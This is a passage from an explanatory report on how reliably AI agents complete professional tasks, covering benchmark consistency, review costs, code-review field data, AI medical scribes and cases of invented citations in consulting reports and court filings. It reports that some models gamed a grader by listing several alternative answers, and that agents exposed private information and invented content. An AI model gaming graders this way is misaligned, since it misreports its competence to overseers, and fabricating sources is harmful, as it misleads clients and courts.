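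In a small coding test, a strong model's failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once. It failed the remaining task all three times, and its other two failures fell on one or two tasks, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time. If every run had been equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the expected share would have been 78%.

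### APEX-Agents

The most detailed results for professional work come from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, split equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals each spent five to ten days acting out a client project, producing an average of 166 files, and then wrote tasks that an agent could complete using those files. In one task, according to Brand and Burnham, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach is personal data under EU law, and the folders also contain papers about an unrelated client. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and each task has about four criteria on average.

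In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues published results for eight models that had each attempted every task eight times. These are the top four.

| Model | Single run | At least once in eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

In eight runs of each task, Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of tasks every time, 23.3% some of the time, and 63.3% never. On the tasks it sometimes passed, it succeeded in about 45% of runs. If its average success rate of 24% had applied equally to every task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same single-run score, but Claude's successes were more concentrated on tasks it passed every time.

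The task writers could test their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make the tasks harder. The two highest-scoring models weren't among these three, which may have given them an advantage.

Single-run scores have risen quickly since then. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score in June, at 49.6%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on a revised version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor ran all these tests itself.

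Some of the rise comes from changes to the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that Mercor cut the set to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall. Some models had also been giving several alternative answers to questions with one right answer. The new judge, unlike the old one, gives no credit for this even if the right answer is among them. The original tasks are also public, so developers could have trained later models on them.

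The latest published figure for consistency is from the September revision, in which GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks in all four runs, more than any other model. This isn't directly comparable with January's 13.4%, because the tasks are now clearer and a model needed only four successes instead of eight. The current leaderboard uses three runs per task, but Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists only the single-run rate and the mean score. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 84.2%, could have passed anywhere from about 60% to 84% of tasks in all three runs.

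Bennett and colleagues also examined why an agent passes a task in one run and fails it in another. In some runs, a model searched the project's emails and found which method the client preferred, while in others it didn't search them. Every model was told that the files could contain such information, yet Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched communications in only about 15% of runs. Both did considerably better when they searched. An employer may be able to prevent some of these failures with a scaffold that makes the agent search before it answers.

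Inconsistent grading can also make an agent look inconsistent. On a sample that Mercor's staff labelled by hand, the new judge wrongly failed 8.0% of correct items. If these errors were independent, a flawless agent would pass a task with four criteria in all four runs only 26% of the time (0.92¹⁶). GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, so the judge's errors must be rarer on most tasks or concentrated on a few. The errors still lower the all-runs score more than the single-run score.

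### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and more runs, but its tasks are personal rather than professional. It has 100 everyday tasks, derived from patterns in more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. The agent usually has to work through a large collection of files, some outdated or contradictory, much as it would in an office. The figures below come from the December edition, which covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, up from 12 models and 53,100 attempts in November. It includes three attempts at each task for every combination of model, scaffold and effort setting.

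| | Single run | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| All models | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

Even the best agents fail nearly four attempts in ten, and GPT-6 Astra succeeds on every attempt for fewer than half of the tasks. The scaffold can affect consistency more than the average pass rate. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 65.3% of single runs in the Hermes scaffold and 63.0% in Claude Code, a gap of about two points. Its rate of success in all three runs was 53.0% in Hermes and 44.7% in Claude Code, a gap of about eight points, though some of that gap could be chance because there were only 100 tasks.

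Many of the failures wouldn't have mattered much to the user. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and travel time, and name the files it relied on. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, mostly because the agent didn't name all the required files in the rest. Requiring every file is pedantic for a family dinner, but a newspaper editor who needs to trace every figure to its source would be right to insist on it.

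ShellBench also has safety criteria, such as not exposing private information. Agents failed at least one of these in 17.1% of attempts, and in 11.2% of the attempts that were otherwise correct. These figures don't measure harm, because an agent can fail a criterion by leaving something out. The criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to account for collecting a child from school, and an agent can fail it by not mentioning the child. The judge may also be too strict, since human annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. But an agent that exposes private information while getting the task right is a concern for any office, because a reviewer who looks only at the finished document wouldn't notice.

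### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve of the form

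chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The new figures cover tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Models did worse when success depended on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

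METR has also published 80% horizons, which are much shorter. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures determine the curve, with b at about 0.81, and the rest of the table is calculated from it. The last column assumes that success falls off at the same rate for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
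|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The bottom rows are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it would still be misleading to treat 27 hours as the amount of work an employer can safely delegate, since on the same curve the model would fail about 6% of one-hour tasks.

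The 50% threshold suits METR's purpose of tracking what models are becoming able to do, because a model's results are most informative on tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A threshold for dependability would have to be set where failures are rare, and measuring rare failures takes far more runs. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

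The horizons are uncertain. METR used an older set of tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The method also relies on longer tasks being harder, which wasn't true of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Work inside AI companies seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores and compared it with internal data from OpenAI and Google. This estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate is probably too high, since METR later found a horizon of 27 hours at only 50% success. Using the five-hour horizon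 in the table instead, the gap for OpenAI would still be about 25-fold.

### What success rate a job needs

The calculation in GDPval assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. To allow for errors that get through, let H be the cost of having a professional do the task, R the cost of running the agent and reviewing its work, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. If the professional redoes the work whenever the reviewer finds an error, and never makes one, using the agent pays when its success rate w satisfies

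w > 1 − (H − R) / (c × H + (1 − c) × L).

If the reviewer catches everything, this reduces to R / H, the same rule as before. The next table shows the required success rate for a task that a professional would charge $100 to do, when the agent and the review together cost $20. The column without review treats the agent's own cost as negligible.

| Loss from an uncaught error | No review | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 99% |
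|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 58% | 27% |
| $10,000 | 99% | 93% | 60% |
| $100,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |

Raising the share of errors a reviewer catches from 90% to 99% lowers the required success rate as much as making each uncaught error ten times cheaper. The same agent can therefore be good enough for one profession and useless to another. A programmer can often run tests that expose a mistake within minutes, while an omission like the one in Anna's tax advice is costly and hard to notice. The best score on APEX-Agents is 76.7% in law and 95.3% in consulting, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. If a law firm's work resembled the test and an uncaught error cost it $10,000, the agent with the best law score would be worth using with a reviewer who catches 99% of errors, but not with one who catches 90%.

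The number of tasks also matters. If a payroll clerk gives an agent 200 corrections a month and each has a 99% chance of being right, two payslips a month will be wrong on average, and the chance of a month with no errors is only 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). Employees will usually report being underpaid but may not report being overpaid.

### How often professionals get it wrong

Defenders of agents reply that human professionals make mistakes too, which lowers the required success rate. If a professional succeeds with probability q, an agent whose work nobody reviews is the cheaper choice when

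w > q − H / L.

For the $100 task with a possible loss of $10,000, the agent's threshold falls from 99% to 96% if a professional is right 97% of the time.

Using this rule requires knowing q, which the benchmarks rarely measure. For APEX-Agents, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks redid 96 of them from scratch. Vidgen and colleagues used the results to check the rubrics and time estimates. They report that the experts took an average of 1.37 hours, but not what share of the tasks the experts passed. GDPval's win-or-tie rate isn't an error rate for either the models or the human experts.

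METR's data do include human failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR bases a task's length on successful human attempts, although no human succeeded on some of the tasks. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that people often fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. The people METR hires know less about a project than an employee would, so they probably fail more often than an experienced employee would.

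Mercor reports one direct comparison between a model and people, in grading rather than banking or law. Its new judge model was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders at deciding whether an answer was correct or hedged between several options. People who check an agent's work may therefore miss problems that another model would catch.

Nobody appears to have tested professionals eight times on the same task, so it isn't known whether people are more consistent than agents. Such a test would be hard to run because people would remember their earlier answers. But mistakes probably differ more from one professional to the next than from one attempt to the next by the same agent, which makes a second opinion useful. On ShellBench, about two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times with the same setup, so asking the same agent again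 would usually have produced another failure.

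## How far test results carry over to workplaces

An employer who knows an agent's benchmark score still has to guess how well the agent will do with the firm's files and reviewers. Some researchers have compared the tests with real jobs to see what the tests leave out. Others have measured output, review and errors after people began using AI at work.

### What three benchmarks leave out

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI, when the top scores were 4%, 74% and 30% respectively. They expect scores on all three to rise as AI becomes more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that an agent could take over a whole job. Top scores on GDPval and a revised version of APEX-Agents have since passed 84%, so their caution about high scores now applies to both.

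In one GDPval task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a prospective client. It gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and has to look up some international standards online. A real account manager would probably also need to know which discounts the company allows and whether the factory can deliver on time. Brand and Burnham point out that tasks in all three tests are isolated from a company's policies, processes and strategy. The designers also removed confidential and personal information, which can make the data simpler than the original.

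GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files each task requires. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and half-finished projects for the agent to sort through, but about 90% of its tasks ask for a written answer rather than a finished file. About 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. These tasks have become easier because an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

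Brand and Burnham predict that high-scoring agents would change people's jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers already do.

### Most tests are about software

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, used O\*NET to build two classifications of work, one by job family and occupation and the other by activity, such as getting information or coordinating with other people. They had GPT-5 match each of 10,288 sampled tasks, based on its instructions, to every relevant branch of both classifications. In a manual check, annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches.

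The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved it. Legal work is 70% digital but made up only 0.3% of the examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since software tasks are easy to specify and a program can check the results.

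The range of activities was narrow too. Many tasks involved getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by their importance in each occupation. Very few tasks involved interacting with other people, although most jobs require it. The study predates JobBench and Agents' Last Exam. These benchmarks cover more professions, but neither tests conversation with colleagues.

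Wang and colleagues also examined how success changed with the complexity of the work. They divided records of agents' attempts into steps, such as editing a slide's layout, and used the number of steps as the measure of complexity. If SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the success rate that a user requires, an agent's level of autonomy is

max {k : SR(k) ≥ H},

the largest number of steps at which the agent is still good enough. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the user requires 80% success. Its level is then four, because 0.95⁴ is 81% and 0.95⁵ is 77%. To reach ten steps, it would have to get each step right about 98% of the time.

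Agents succeeded far less often on more complex tasks, even in software, where they did best. In most other fields, few tasks had more than six steps, so the benchmarks show little about how agents would handle longer workflows. The method may explain part of the fall, because the steps come from the agents' own attempts, and an agent that gets lost could make a simple task look complex. The researchers tried to prevent this by merging repeated actions, and a language model agreed with their ordering of tasks in 82.6% of comparisons.

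On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, projects that took people longer were no harder for agents. The two results are compatible because hours and steps measure different things. Brand and Burnham suggest that many of the projects take a long time because they involve a lot of fiddly detail.

Wang and colleagues advise users to split a job into smaller tasks when an agent isn't reliable enough to do all of it. This should raise the success rate on each task, but someone then has to divide the job sensibly and make sure the parts fit together.

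### Why a test can be too harsh or too kind

Tests may understate what agents can do because they restrict agents more than an office would. JobBench stops them after 60 minutes, and most tests don't let them ask questions. The tools provided can also limit agents' performance. Brand and Burnham note that an early Remote Labor Index setup ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools, many of them unfamiliar versions of software libraries that the models could probably have used better directly.

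In an office, a person can also correct an agent's mistakes, but the two together don't always do better than the agent alone. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested both people and models in a simulated organisation. People scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with an AI assistant. In a second study with a wider range of tasks, people with the assistant did worse than the best models working alone, whether the tasks were easy or hard for models. However, none of the participants had worked in the simulated organisation before. An employee with ten years' experience at a real organisation would know things that a newcomer or a model couldn't find in its files.

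Other features of tests make agents look better than they would at work. Test instructions are usually clearer than a manager's, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions in GDPval. Few tests include colleagues who are late with their part or disagree about what they want. Mistakes in a test also don't carry over to the next task, whereas a wrong figure in a company's January accounts can distort February's.

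The tests alone can't show which of these effects is larger. Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google suggests that tests overstate agents' abilities in software, since agents in that data reached 80% success only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Even an agent that would do the work well may go unused. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, Lee (2026) gives reasons that include cost, access to data, legal constraints, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. Many workers express distrust of AI, which could limit their acceptance. Lee also warns that firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns. The first firms to report results are therefore likely to have done better than later adopters will.

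### Twice as many code changes and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

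The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't increase their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI may not be responsible for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same months, and estimated that adopting and continuing to use it raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among everyone at once, and could have come from better AI tools or something else.

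The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped largely by letting software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total also grew, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). In calculating the time saved by trying an agent first, GDPval assumes that a professional reviews every attempt. This company made part of its gain by skipping that review for more of its changes.

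The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is reassuring given how much less people were reading. But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and thinks it is serious enough. The measure misses code that works but is hard to maintain, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses other defects and incidents. Because the total number of changes grew, the number of reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold.

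The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect from the first line of code to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

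| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do: deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and preparing the release. Extra code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

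A simplified version of their model with one stage shows how strong this limit is. Let x be the amount of code and h the amount of human effort at the next stage, both relative to their levels before AI. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5 × h⁻³)^(−1/3).

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If human effort at the later stage also rises by half, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 80%. A company in this position would gain far more from extra reviewers than from a faster agent.

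Counting releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

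### Reviewing AI's work in clinics and other offices

Medicine provides some of the best field evidence outside software, because many doctors now use AI scribes. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and approves. It does much less than an agent, but reviewing its work poses the same problem.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had included or attributed wrongly in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that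 the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

Of the 960 notes with data on editing, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. If 5.3% of these unchanged notes also contained serious errors, about 0.8% of all notes, or around 60 of the 7,545, would contain a serious error that the physician had left in place. The true figure could be much lower, because physicians have no reason to change a good draft. But the 5.3% could be too low, because physicians rated drafts of their own consultations and may have forgotten the same details that the scribe left out. The scribes are more than two years old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

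*For the record*, a review of research on such tools, cites a finding that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also notes that omissions are particularly hard to find. People checking an agent's legal or financial work could catch fewer errors, because errors in reasoning may be harder to spot than errors in transcription.

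If human reviewers catch slightly fewer errors, an organisation may be able to delegate much less work to an agent. *READY or Not* (2026) analysed 496 policies for deciding which cases an agent handles and which go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. For 311 of the policies, the only way to meet the reliability target was to send every case to a person and not use the agent at all.

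Reviewing AI output doesn't necessarily get quicker with practice. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider between April 2024 and October 2025. The median editing time was 93 seconds per note, and it didn't fall significantly as clinicians gained experience. That figure excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians may have accepted unchanged, corrected in another program or thrown away. In a survey of 177 regular users, the estimated time for a whole note fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72, but the survey excluded people who had stopped using the scribe. Some of the researchers had ties to the scribe's maker.

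Measured time savings are smaller. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. Those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled work, a useful saving but only about 3% of that time.

In customer service, AI made the work faster and more pleasant for customers without solving more of their problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave some support staff an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. Staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Among the staff with the best previous ratings, using the assistant lowered ratings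 and increased repeat contacts, possibly because it interrupted the way they worked.

The Alibaba result is a reason for caution about GDPval's blind comparisons, because graders there also judge work by how good it seems. A customer can rate a quick, polite answer highly and only later discover that the refund never arrived. Alibaba built its assistant in 2023, so the effects may differ in size for current systems, but a customer can be satisfied before the problem is solved whichever model is used.

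Quality is also hard to measure in studies of accounting. Accountants who used AI completed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and produced reports with 12% more detail, according to WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026), but more detail doesn't mean fewer errors. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents had median running times of 7 to 12 minutes on tasks estimated to take auditors 2 to 12 hours. The estimates leave out review by a senior auditor and the correction of mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much time an audit firm would save.

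Better tools can reduce the time that review takes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check whether a court case meets the requirements for a judgment when the defendant hasn't responded. In the test, reviewers worked 24% to 34% faster with the software and were also more accurate. It gave them citations to check, much like the source log in JobBench's assignment on lead in drinking water.

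### Errors that reached clients and courts

On 4 July 2025, the Australian government published a report on its welfare system that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about $290,000. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Neither Deloitte nor the government department caught the errors before publication. An outside researcher found them, and they became public in August (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and refunded part of the fee, but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In November, Deloitte faced similar allegations over a health report for a Canadian provincial government (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated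 research in a million-dollar report*).

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete training on AI and independently check everything the AI produced. On 9 April 2026, the firm nevertheless filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court with invented cases and misquoted authorities. The lawyers hadn't followed the rules, and the firm's ordinary citation check also failed (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Opposing lawyers found the errors. The firm apologised to the judge on 18 April, submitted a corrected motion and reviewed its other filings in the case.

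In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted citations from an AI program without checking them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reported that the lawyer had to take a course on AI in legal work and set up procedures at the firm to prevent a repeat.

These cases show that AI errors get past professional review, including at firms with money, expertise and written rules, but not how often this happens. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that a database of similar court incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many of the entries involve people without a lawyer, so the total isn't a count of professional failures.

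The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = N × e × m × d,

where N is the number of AI-assisted documents, e the share with an error, m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and d the chance that somebody later discovers and reports a missed error. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted documents and their opponents became three times as likely to find and report invented citations, the database would grow fifteenfold, about as much as it did, without any change in how often AI makes mistakes or reviewers miss them.

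The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up a citation and can show within minutes that the case doesn't exist. No such opponent checks tax advice that omits a deadline, like the advice to Anna about selling her condo. The client may never learn that the advice caused the loss, and a client who does may still not know that AI was involved.

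Physicians in the pilot at the University of California, Davis rated good drafts as well as bad ones, which made it possible to estimate an error rate. To estimate one for court filings, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings, including those that nobody complained about.
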